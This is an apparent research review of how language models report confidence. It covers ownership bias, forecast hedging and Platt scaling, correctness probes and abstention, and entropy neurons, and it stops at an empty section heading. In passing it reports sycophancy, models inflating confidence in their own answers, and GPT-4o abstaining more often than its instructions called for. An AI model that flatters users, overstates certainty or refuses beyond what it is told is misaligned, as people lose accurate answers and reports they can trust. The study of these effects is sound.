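Models usually rate their answers in the same conversation in which they gave them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this alone raises confidence. In a chat model's input, each message is marked as coming from the user or the assistant. The researchers placed an answer to an MMLU question either in the assistant's message, as if the model had given it, or in the user's, and then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. They did this for all four options of each question and measured confidence in three ways: as a percentage, as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", and as the probability the model gave to the token "true" when asked whether the answer was correct.

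All six open models gave higher confidence for answers in the assistant's message, on all three measures. The average difference was 16 percentage points for the "true" probability, 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. When the models stated percentages, the difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B. GPT-5.2 showed differences of 8 to 22 points. On three other sets of questions, including school maths, the average difference for the open models was between 8 and 20 points.

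Exactly one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Averaged over the models, and depending on the measure, the total ranged from 198% to 315% when the answers were in the assistant's message and from 135% to 243% when they were in the user's.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias and suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct, since it would not have given one in which it had low confidence. This inference is partly justified in ordinary use, where a model normally gives the answer to which it assigned the highest probability. It is not justified in this experiment, because the researchers chose the answers and the model would have rejected most of them. Sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with their users, should have had the opposite effect and raised confidence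 in the user's answers.

This is a controlled comparison, but it changes more than one thing. The assistant version asks about "your answer" and the user version about "the answer", and the user version presents the question and answer together in a single message. The wording could account for part of the effect. The experiment also says more about how a finished assistant treats its own messages than about how training produced that habit. (Studies that look for the circuits inside a model that raise its stated confidence come later.)

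The finding suggests an easy remedy, which is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking for a rating. On MMLU this lowered ECE by an average of 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 for the three measures. Almost anything that lowered confidence would have helped, since three-quarters of the options were wrong and the reported confidence was too high. ECE doesn't measure whether the remedy also made it easier to separate right answers from wrong ones.

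### Confidence that hardly depends on the answer

Even when the answers were in the user's message, the totals were well over 100%. This suggests that the reported confidence also depends too little on which answer the model is rating. A model that ignored the answer and wrote 60% for each of the four options would total 240%, close to the highest figure for users' answers. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues plotted confidence separately for right and wrong options, they saw no clear difference in most cases. The plot shows only a correlation, and doesn't show what the reports depend on instead.

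One way to investigate why stated confidence runs high is to ask models for their confidence without having them answer. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) showed models ten questions at a time and asked how many they could answer correctly, then used a separate prompt to collect the answers. They call this method answer-free confidence estimation. The closest comparison is a quiz prompt, in which the model answers the ten questions and estimates its score in the same reply. The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology at high school, college and expert level. Figures are ECEs, and the averages cover all nine combinations of subject and level.

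| Model | Average, quiz | Average, answer-free | Expert chemistry, quiz | Expert chemistry, answer-free | College biology, quiz | College biology, answer-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.247 | 0.145 | 0.472 | 0.222 | 0.050 | 0.171 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.138 | 0.528 | 0.217 | 0.079 | 0.171 |
| GPT-4o | 0.179 | 0.132 | 0.306 | 0.161 | 0.050 | 0.036 |

The averages here come from the paper's results for each subject, because its own column of averages seems to have the rows for Claude and GPT-4o swapped. This error carries over to the gain reported for GPT-4o. The paper reports that ECE fell by 58.4% compared with asking for an answer and a confidence together on each question, but GPT-4o's results for the nine subjects imply a 43% reduction.

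Leaving out the answer made the biggest difference on hard questions, where the models had been most overconfident. On college biology, which all three models answered with about 90% accuracy or better, it made Llama and Claude less well calibrated. One would expect this pattern if the method mainly lowered stated confidence overall, since that helps on hard questions and hurts on easy ones. Xu and colleagues found that only GPT-4o's estimates became clearly more sensitive to difficulty. Llama's and Claude's stayed fairly flat, which the researchers interpret as a sign that these models default to a standard level of confidence.

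The models also stated higher confidence when told to answer as an expert than as a layperson, although their accuracy was similar. Their confidence varied with the race, gender and age of the person they were told to answer as. The change in confidence therefore came from the description of the speaker and had little to do with the answers.

These comparisons are interventions on the prompt, and they support the idea that producing an answer raises the confidence that follows it. However, they involve models from 2024 and a cruder kind of report than a rating for each question, since an estimate of six out of ten doesn't identify which four answers to check. A rating made before the answer also can't reflect errors the model makes while writing it, such as a slip in a calculation. Separating the rating from the task therefore lowers confidence but loses some of the information that a good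 report would need.

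## Why forecasts are pulled towards the middle

Confidence can also be too uniform and too low. When forecasting, a model may give probabilities near 50% both to events that are nearly certain to go one way and to events that could go either way. Suppose events given 60% happen 85% of the time, and events given 40% happen 15% of the time. These forecasts rank the events correctly but understate the difference between them, so they are compressed without being overconfident.

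In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) report this pattern in a forecasting system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten copies of a model, usually OpenAI's o3, each search the news independently and give a probability. A supervisor model looks for disagreements, runs more searches and may revise the average of their forecasts. A formula then moves the result away from 50%.

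Hedging is hard to recognise in a single forecast, as their two examples of it show. In one, o3 gave a 60% chance that an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month. The index did rise, but o3 had found that it rises in about 61% of months, so 60% was reasonable. In the other, o3 considered whether César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later, and lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. That month included the Paris Olympics, so some caution made sense. Only a large set of forecasts can show whether events given a 60% chance happen more than 60% of the time.

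### Stretching the log-odds

The system's final formula is a form of Platt scaling, which changes a forecast $p$ into $p'$ by

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

If $a$ is above 1, forecasts move away from 0.50, and if it is below 1, they move towards it. The constant $b$ shifts all forecasts in the same direction. With $a = 1.7$ and $b = 0$, a forecast of 0.70 has log-odds of 0.85, which become 1.44, or a probability of 0.81. A forecast of 0.30 becomes 0.19 and 0.95 becomes 0.99, while 0.50 stays the same. Fitting $a$ and $b$ to questions with known outcomes uses the same regression that gives the calibration slope.

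Alur and colleagues mainly used a fixed $a$ of $\sqrt{3}$ (about 1.73), taken from earlier theoretical work. The table gives Brier scores on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public data series. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| System, average of ten runs, uncorrected | 0.1140 |
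| The same with $a = \sqrt{3}$ | 0.1076 |
| The same with Platt scaling fitted on another benchmark | 0.1104 |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.1110 |
| General public, median | 0.1451 |

The correction moved the system from slightly behind the superforecasters to slightly ahead, but the final difference is not statistically significant. On 1,610 harder questions from 322 prediction markets, the full system scored 0.126, and the market prices scored 0.111.

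These tests used events that had already happened, so a search could return articles written after the outcome. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of search results were such articles, and excluding the suspect results hardly changed the score. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, still concludes that parity with superforecasters is unproven, because people have done better in live comparisons. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that superforecasters led the best models by 0.017 on ForecastBench's own leaderboard.

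The gap has since narrowed in another live comparison. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bots trailed by 1.25 points per question, which was not a significant difference. In the second quarter of 2025, bots had trailed by 20 points. These scores measure overall accuracy, so they don't show whether the bots' remaining errors come from hedging.

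### Hedged, calibrated or too bold

Metaculus also tested Platt scaling on other people's bots. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, it improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones, using forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025. The first gain is more than twice Bridgewater's 0.0064, but it doesn't establish that the bots hedged, because some of it may come from $b$. Metaculus reports that 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the second quarter resolved "no". On those questions, a bot that always forecast 50% would score 0.25, and shifting every forecast to 20% would improve that to 0.16 without any stretching.

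The synthesis also describes a system by Phan and colleagues. On 177 past Metaculus questions, Platt scaling lowered the system's Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934. The human crowd scored 0.0952, so the correction again moved the system from slightly worse than the crowd to slightly better. However, nobody had applied the same correction to the crowd's forecasts, and an informal attempt to reproduce the result on other questions failed.

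Other forecasters see little need for a correction. Cassi, a company whose system tied for second place on the ForecastBench leaderboard, uses o3 and GPT-5 without one. It told Bastani and colleagues that current models already give broadly well-calibrated forecasts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) found that calibration errors were small for many models across 1,367 live events. However, the prompts included current market prices, so the good calibration could have come from those prices. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) averaged the football forecasts of seven models and found no consistent bias in either direction.

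*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) found overconfidence when five models forecast 300 questions from the US prediction market Kalshi that resolved in October and November 2025. The prompts contained the question and its rules but no news. Four models had Brier scores between 0.339 and 0.433, much worse than the 0.24 they would have got by stating the 40% base rate every time.

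The worst of these scores probably reflects a misunderstanding. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 gave a probability below 50% only once. If those figures had all been probabilities of "yes" and its answers had matched them, it would have been right about 40% of the time. It was right 65% of the time, so it must often have answered "no" and given its confidence in "no". On that reading, its average confidence of 80% was about 15 points too high, whereas Nel's calibration error is nearly 40 points. It was still overconfident, since 28% of the answers it gave with more than 90% confidence were wrong.

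Claude Opus 4.5 is a clearer case because its probabilities mostly match its answers. The 36 events it gave an average probability of 5% happened 19% of the time, and the 20 it gave an average of 95% happened 70% of the time. Its forecasts were too far from the middle, as were those of the model in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*.

The best evidence of hedging comes from a system that searches the news and averages ten runs of a 2025 model. Single models without access to news show the clearest overconfidence, so hedging is not a general trait of current models.

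### Why averages need stretching

Even if every forecaster is calibrated, their average can be too cautious. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, and each finds separate evidence that makes an event four times as likely to happen as not. Both say 80%, so their average is 80%. But someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%. This doubles the log-odds, so the right correction is $a = 2$.

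If both forecasters had read the same article, the combined evidence would still give 80%, and the right $a$ would be 1. In an intermediate case, they share evidence that doubles the odds, and each also has private evidence that doubles them again. Each says 80%, but the combined odds are 8 to 1, or 89%, which requires $a = 1.5$. The right stretch depends on how much of their information the forecasters share. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves more generally that, for one method of averaging, a small stretch is more likely to improve the average than to worsen it on any non-trivial problem.

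Averaging can also pull forecasts towards the middle when the runs differ only by chance. If the evidence supports 90%, one run might give 97% and another 70%, which are about equally far from 90% in log-odds. Their average is 84%. Averaging is still worthwhile because it cancels some of the individual runs' errors. Averaging ten runs improved Alur and colleagues' Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140.

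These examples start from even odds, but many events have a different base rate. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) uses rain in Phoenix, Arizona, which falls on about 10% of days. There, a forecast of 40% is more extreme than one of 30%, although it is closer to 50%. If two forecasters with separate evidence both say 30%, combining their evidence gives about 62%. Platt scaling with $a = 1.73$ and $b = 0$ would lower the forecast to 19%, which is the wrong direction. The correct formula stretches from the base rate $p_0$:

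$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + a\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right)$$

This is Platt scaling with a $b$ that depends on the base rate. It only works if the forecasters' starting point is sound. Peker and Wilkening (2024) warn in *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* that stretching forecasts away from 50% can make calibration worse when forecasters share a biased starting point. This is a particular risk with repeated runs of one model, because they all have the same training.

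### Caution or missing information

Alur and colleagues think the hedging probably comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, but this is a guess because they did not compare o3 with a base model. Their explanation also requires post-training to make models too cautious about the future but overconfident about facts. That is possible if raters like firm answers to factual questions and careful answers about the future, but none of these studies tested it.

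Superforecasters have had no such training, yet their forecasts also benefited from a stretch. Their best value of $a$ was 1.72, compared with 2.27 for Bridgewater's system. Averaging can explain the human figure, which applies to the median of about eight people per question. It explains the system's figure less well, because ten runs of one model probably share more information than eight people do and so should need a smaller stretch. A stronger tendency for the model's individual forecasts to fall too close to 50% would account for the difference. But raising $a$ from 1.73 to 2.27 improved the system's score only modestly, so the data don't determine the best value precisely. Fitting $a$ to single runs would be a better test, because it would remove the effect of averaging.

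A forecast near the base rate can also reflect how little information the model has. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reports that earlier work found single models without search performed close to chance. Stretching such forecasts towards 0% or 100% adds no information. If events given a 55% chance happen 55% of the time, the forecasts are already calibrated, and improving them requires better evidence rather than a different formula.

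Models don't reliably become more cautious when they lack information, though. In a live test on 64 markets, Bridgewater's system had a Brier score of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, so without search the system must have been confidently wrong on many questions. The choice of markets may have exaggerated this. The test included only markets that closed within days, and a question about whether something will happen by December closes early mainly if it happens.

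### When stretching does harm

A calibrated forecast of 0.70 has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Stretching it to 0.81 increases the expected score by the square of the change, about 0.012, which is nearly twice what Bridgewater's system gained from its correction. If the event's true probability had been 0.81, the same stretch would have reduced the expected score by the same amount.

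The correction does more harm when forecasts are already too bold. Applying $a = \sqrt{3}$ to the group averages that Nel published for Claude Opus 4.5 raises its Brier score from 0.227 to about 0.246. Claude was the only one of the five models to beat the base rate, and with the correction it would no longer have done so.

Fitting the correction to past forecasts is safer than fixing it in advance, but one setting may not suit every kind of question. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* warns that a single fitted correction can pull well-calibrated extreme forecasts too far towards the middle, so it fits a separate shift for each source of questions.

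Stretching forecasts can also seem to help by luck when many outcomes depend on the same event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) illustrates this with a hidden coin that decides whether a series of later coins land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. A calibrated forecaster, who can't see the hidden coin, gives heads a probability of 1/2 on every toss. One bold forecaster always says 2/3 and another always says 1/3. In a long series, one of the bold forecasters will almost certainly beat the calibrated one, even though each does worse on average over many such contests. Bridgewater's 498 questions all start from the same day in July 2024, so a few shared events, such as a fall in the stock market, could have affected how much stretching seemed to help.

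In a survey described in *AI forecasting in 2026*, 38% of the winners of an autumn 2025 tournament capped how extreme their bots' forecasts could be, and winners who did so tended to score higher. A bot that misreads a question can be almost certain of the wrong outcome, and under a logarithmic score a wrong forecast of 99% is penalised 4.6 points, compared with 3.0 for one of 95%. A cap can be combined with a stretch. With $a = 1.7$ and a cap of 95%, a forecast of 70% still rises to 81%, but one of 95% stays at 95%.

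## What internal states hold about correctness

A probe may find differences between a model's internal states for right and wrong answers, even when the model reports nearly the same confidence for every answer. Finding these differences does not show that the model uses them.

### Training and testing a probe

To build a probe for correctness, researchers mark a model's answers as right or wrong and record the internal state $h$ at a chosen layer and token. They then fit a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

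$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

is high for right answers and low for wrong ones, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The vector $w$ defines a direction, and the probe's output depends only on how far a state lies along it. Researchers prefer linear probes because, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) explains, they are simple enough to show what a state contains without learning the task themselves.

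Even a linear probe can fit noise. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses 444 programming tasks and states of 2,560 numbers each. A linear formula with that many inputs can match almost any set of 444 labels, so it has to be tested on tasks left out of training. States from one chain of reasoning are also so alike that a probe could score well by matching test states to training states from the same chain. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* therefore keeps all the states from a question on the same side of the training-test split.

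A probe could also succeed through a shortcut, such as measuring prompt length. In the programming study, prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether the model's code would pass its tests. To guard against this shortcut, the researchers also ran the probe after removing from each of the 2,560 numbers whatever a linear formula could predict from prompt length.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that a successful probe shows that information is present, whether or not the model uses it. Later layers respond to only some directions in the residual stream. If right and wrong answers differ only along a direction that nothing later responds to, a probe can detect the difference, but the difference can't affect the output. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the output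 changes.

### An evaluation formed just after the answer

In a study at the 2026 ICML conference, Kumaran and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B on 7,858 trivia questions, and it got 77.4% right. In a new prompt, they then showed the model each question with its earlier answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

The model might compute its confidence only at the colon before the rating, or it might evaluate the answer as soon as the answer ends and retrieve the result when a rating is needed. The state at the newline after the answer can help distinguish these possibilities, because it cannot depend on later tokens and the prompt's first mention of confidence comes after it. If that state controls the later rating, the model must have evaluated the answer in some form by that point.

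The researchers first tried steering. They averaged the states for 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 it had rated "No chance", and took the difference between the averages. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference could not simply reflect correctness. They scaled this vector to 3% of the state's usual size, multiplied it by 2 or 5, and added or subtracted it at one position and layer. Steering at the newline clearly raised or lowered the ratings, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the colon before the rating worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the newline, or at the colon before the answer, where the model produces the answer's first token.

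Patching tests whether a position contains enough information to restore a rating. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which reduced Gemma's confidence to the lowest class on 200 questions that it had rated highly. They then restored the original state at a single position and layer. Restoring the newline in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, which would raise a rating that had fallen from 0.85 to 0.05 to about 0.24. Restoring the next token recovered effectively nothing (−1.4%). Restoring the colon in late layers recovered almost everything, as expected, because the colon's final state directly produces the rating.

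Noising, by contrast, leaves the answer intact and replaces the state at one position with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence cases. Doing this at the newline changed some ratings and weakened but did not eliminate the model's preference for its original rating.

The newline seems to hold more than a copy of the answer from which the model later works out its confidence. The researchers swapped newline states between questions. States from low-confidence questions lowered high ratings, and states from high-confidence questions raised low ones, by more than swaps between questions with similar ratings did. A copied answer would not explain the rise in low ratings, because an answer to a different question should look wrong and lower the rating.

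Finally, the researchers traced the route by blocking attention, which stops one position from using information from another. They used a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, and blocked attention in 12 layers at a time.

| Blocked connection | Ratings changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| From the colon to the question and answer | About 10%, same as control | – |
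| From the newline to the answer | About 20% | 22–28 |
| From the colon to the newline | About 21% | 30–36 |

The order of the layers is consistent with the model forming an evaluation at the newline and later passing it to the colon. The computation at the colon also depends little on direct access to the question and answer, which is evidence against the model calculating the evaluation only at that point.

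### How much of the rating takes this route

Most ratings stay the same when researchers disturb only the newline. With the longer prompt that lists ten phrases, blocking the colon's access to the newline had no effect, probably because the more than one hundred tokens between them can pass the information on. Stopping every later token from drawing on the newline changed 20% of the ratings. Doing the same for the last token of the answer changed 50%, but only 20% if the newline could still draw on that token. So the newline can preserve many ratings by itself, but the model can often produce the same rating without it. Kumaran and colleagues call the route through the newline dominant, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

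They also say that the model forms the evaluation automatically as it answers. But the prompt begins by telling Gemma that it will see an answer it gave earlier, which might lead it to evaluate that answer even though the prompt doesn't mention confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues also found that the newline played a specific role in Gemma on maths and multiple-choice questions, and in Qwen2.5-7B. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, patching and swapping at the newline worked, but noising had no effect. Probes detected information about confidence throughout the written reasoning, increasing towards the end, so the model probably had other copies of that information to use.

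### More than token probability, but no more accurate

Gemma's stated confidence reflects more than its token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues summarised the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens in six ways, including the mean, the minimum and the value for the first token. Together these explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The newline's activations at layer 40 explained a further 38%.

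Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Stated confidence still predicted correctness slightly less well than the answer's average log-probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. The 38% also measures information present at the newline, not information the model uses, because layer 40 comes after the layers in which information moves from the newline to the colon. Probes could also decode confidence and correctness from the token after the newline, although none of the interventions there changed the rating.

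Kumaran's later study suggests that the additional information relates to whether the model will give its answer or abstain. Models first answered a question and rated their confidence, then decided in a separate step whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know". Across four models without reasoning and two datasets, the phrase ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.26 higher. For token probabilities, the difference ranged from −0.06 to 0.14 and was mostly near zero or negative.

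That gap could arise even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever the estimate falls below some level, the estimate will predict abstention better than it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted abstention but was close to chance at predicting correctness. In Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the internal state just after the answer contained information about whether the model would abstain, before the prompt mentioned abstaining. The evaluation in the earlier study may therefore be closer to a readiness to stand by the answer than to an estimate that the answer is right.

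### Whether models act on their confidence

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a companion study from March 2026, tested whether internal confidence affects a model's choice to abstain. GPT-4o answered 1,000 factual questions with four answer choices each and got 63.7% right. When also allowed to abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly.

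After temperature scaling, the probability GPT-4o had originally assigned to its answer predicted which questions it would skip. A 0.1 increase in this probability lowered the chance of skipping by about 12 percentage points. This effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, or the amount of relevant text on Wikipedia.

The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 questions. Without steering, it abstained on about 28% of them. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7% between these extremes. Steering thus changed how often the model answered far more than how often its answers were right.

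A mediation analysis attributed 67.1% of the steering effect to probability moving between the abstain option and the real answers, and another 26.2% to a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence. The larger figure is close to circular because Gemma abstains when the abstain option has the highest probability, so measuring how far probability moves towards that option is nearly the same as measuring whether Gemma abstains.

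The steering vector has a similar problem, since the researchers built it from cases that differed in the gap in probability between the best answer and the abstain option. It may therefore include a tendency to abstain as well as confidence. Kumaran's later experiment on Gemma 4 separates the two better because its vector came from stated confidence in a step that never mentioned abstaining. Steering along that vector also changed how often the model abstained.

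In the last part of the study, the researchers told models to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold. GPT-4o's original confidence still predicted its choices, and adding it as a predictor alongside the threshold raised pseudo-$R^2$, a measure of the variation explained, from 0.11 to 0.24. But the model was too cautious. At 80% confidence, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was only 46%. Gemma largely ignored the original instruction, so the researchers used whichever of 20 rewordings made it abstain most often at the highest threshold.

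Stated confidence improved the prediction of abstention in all four models they tested, even after allowing for token probabilities. It did so despite being worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 compared with 0.63 to 0.75. (These figures come from the test questions. For a separate calibration set, the paper gives token probabilities an AUROC of 0.90 in GPT-4o and 0.81 in Gemma, which is hard to reconcile with 0.75 and 0.63 on similar questions.)

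Just before Gemma answered, its internal state contained a good deal of information about how confident it would be but very little about whether it would be right. A probe on that state explained 58% of the variance in Gemma's token-based confidence and 39% of the variance in its stated confidence. A probe for correctness at the same position reached an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 of the token probabilities.

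### Correctness or the model's own opinion

A model's judgement of an answer usually matches whether the answer is right, so a probe trained to detect correctness may detect the judgement instead. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two using cases where they conflict. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered questions about maths and film actors, with eight attempts at each question. Lu took one right and one wrong answer to each question and asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct. The main analysis included only questions for which the model gave "yes" a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for both answers.

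Suppose a probe's score rises by 1 if an answer is right and falls by 1 if it is wrong. The score also rises by 3 if the model endorses the answer and falls by 3 if the model rejects it.

| Answer | Model endorses it | Model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 4 | −2 |
| Wrong | 2 | −4 |

A wrong answer that the model endorses scores 2, and a right answer that it rejects scores −2. The probe still looks like a correctness probe because right answers score higher than wrong ones on average, and by a wide margin if the model usually endorses right answers and rejects wrong ones.

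Lu found this reversal in real models. Even when Lu derived the direction from correctness labels alone, it ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected in all eight tests on the other subject. When Lu estimated separate directions for self-judgement and correctness, the self-judgement direction worked on the other subject in every model, but the correctness direction scored below chance in every test.

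These tests use only cases in which a model firmly misjudges its own answer, so they don't measure how well a probe works overall. If a model usually judges its answers correctly, a probe that detects this judgement will still catch many errors, but it will miss confident mistakes, which users most need to find. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) also found that a probe for the model's own verdict can transfer well between tasks. A probe trained on a task about whether one sentence follows from another reached an AUROC of 0.934 on trivia questions, but one trained on trivia questions reached only 0.587 on the sentence task.

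### How well probes work on new questions

Probes often do well on new questions from the dataset they were trained on, but much worse on other datasets. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes fitted separately to each of four datasets had AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.96, depending on the model and dataset. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. Refitting the probe restored its performance, so the model's internal states did contain the information, but along a different direction for each dataset. Training on several datasets raised the AUROC on a new one by 23 to 42 percentage points in three of the models.

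Transfer also depends on how similar the tasks are. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes worked reasonably well on new datasets in the same domain, especially maths, but not consistently across domains. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), researchers trained a probe on trivia, using only the model's state after it read each question. The probe predicted success on other datasets better than the baseline methods did, except on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where no method predicted well.

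Probes transfer to other datasets much better in some models than in others. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with a rule that always guesses the more common outcome. The small Llama model's probes beat the rule by 18.9 percentage points on their own datasets and by 15.2 on others. On average, the Gemma and Qwen probes did worse than the rule on other datasets, although the Gemma probes clearly beat it on their own.

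The choice of labels can also make a probe look better or worse than it is. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes for uncertainty largely failed on unfamiliar data. For long answers, they performed close to chance when their training labels came from an automatic score called AlignScore. They transferred much better when a language model judged the answers in both training and testing.

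Even a good probe may measure how hard the question is more than whether the answer is correct. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, which trains models to state a probe's estimate as their confidence, cites a 2025 finding that internal states only weakly identify the right response among a model's own samples. The programming study could predict success before the model wrote any code, which also suggests that part of the signal is the difficulty of the task. Such a signal would still help with compressed confidence because it separates easy questions from hard ones, but it would help less in choosing between two answers to the same question.

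### How much spread an imperfect signal allows

A model cannot give calibrated confidence reports that vary widely if its internal signal barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose half of its answers are right, and the signal is normally distributed with the same variance for right and wrong answers. The signal's AUROC then determines how widely the calibrated reports spread.

| AUROC of the internal signal | Range containing about two-thirds of calibrated reports |
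|---|---|
| 0.59 | 42% to 58% |
| 0.75 | 26% to 74% |
| 0.90 | 8% to 92% |
| 1 | Every report is 0% or 100% |

If Gemma's state before it answered factual questions contained only the information the probe found, most reports would be within 16 percentage points of one another even with a perfect readout, and part of the compression would come from missing knowledge. A better probe might find more, so a probe's AUROC is a lower limit on the available information. It can also overstate what the model itself could report, because the probe was trained on thousands of graded answers.

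The correctness signal in hidden states may be weakest when a model lacks the capability to solve a problem, which is when a warning would be most useful. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) counted a failed solution as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being right. The probe missed failures that came from a lack of capability more often than it missed near misses. A model that lacks the knowledge to solve a problem may also lack the knowledge to recognise that its solution is wrong.

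Missing knowledge probably accounts for more of the compression in the forecasting model of *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* than in the small assistants. The forecasting model's stated confidence already matched the probe's resolution, whereas the assistants' near-maximum reports left out distinctions that probes could find.

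## How the internal signal reaches the output

A model's last layer can make its token probabilities sharper or flatter while barely changing their order. Stated confidence involves more steps, because the model first writes an answer and then computes a number. Either process can erase differences in confidence between questions, even if the model's internal states distinguish easy questions from hard ones.

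### Neurons that act like a temperature

Before the model computes its logits, layer normalisation rescales the final state $x$. Leaving out some learned constants, the step is

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \bar x}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(x)}}$$

where $\bar x$ and $\text{Var}(x)$ are the mean and variance of the numbers in the state. The larger these numbers are, the more the step divides them by. Anything that lengthens the state without affecting the logits directly will therefore shrink all the logits together, as a higher temperature would.

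*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed that some neurons do this. A neuron is one number inside a feed-forward layer, and it adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its value. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, the residual stream has 768 numbers at each position, and about a dozen directions in it have almost no effect on any logit. A few neurons in the last layer write almost entirely in those directions. These neurons have unusually large weights even though training penalises large weights, which suggests that they are useful.

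Suppose the part of the state that affects the logits has length 3, and these neurons add a part of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length rises from 3 to 5, so normalisation multiplies every logit by 0.6, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1.67. The probabilities of tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons at their average values and measured how much the model's loss changed. They did this once with the normalisation free to respond and once with its scale held constant. For 100 random neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six of the special neurons, which they call entropy neurons, holding the scale constant removed a substantial part of the effect. They found entropy neurons in five model families, in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

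Later experiments support the mechanism. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes versions of GPT-2 that work without the normalisation step. These models still had entropy neurons, but removing them hardly changed the loss. In *INTRYGUE* (2026), researchers fixed 30 entropy neurons at their average values in each of three models. This consistently made the output distribution sharper, while doing the same to 50 random neurons from the same layer had almost no effect.

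Although these neurons barely change the order of the tokens at one position, they can change which questions get high confidence. Suppose that on each of two questions, a model's top two answers have a logit gap of 3, so it gives its preferred answer a probability of about 95%. If the neurons halve the logits on the second question only, the model's confidence on that question falls to 82%. A model that uses these neurons more when it is likely to be wrong will have better resolution.

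GPT-2 Small seems to use one neuron this way. On web text, the neuron slightly increased the loss when the model's prediction was right and prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong. The neuron also responded to repetition when Stolfo and colleagues gave the model the same 100 tokens twice, which made the second copy easy to predict. Preventing the neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average cut the output entropy on the second copy by up to 70%.

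They also found neurons that regulate confidence differently, by moving the output towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in text, which a model tends to fall back on when it is uncertain. These neurons act on the logits directly, so they do not work like a temperature.

### Sharpening in the last layers

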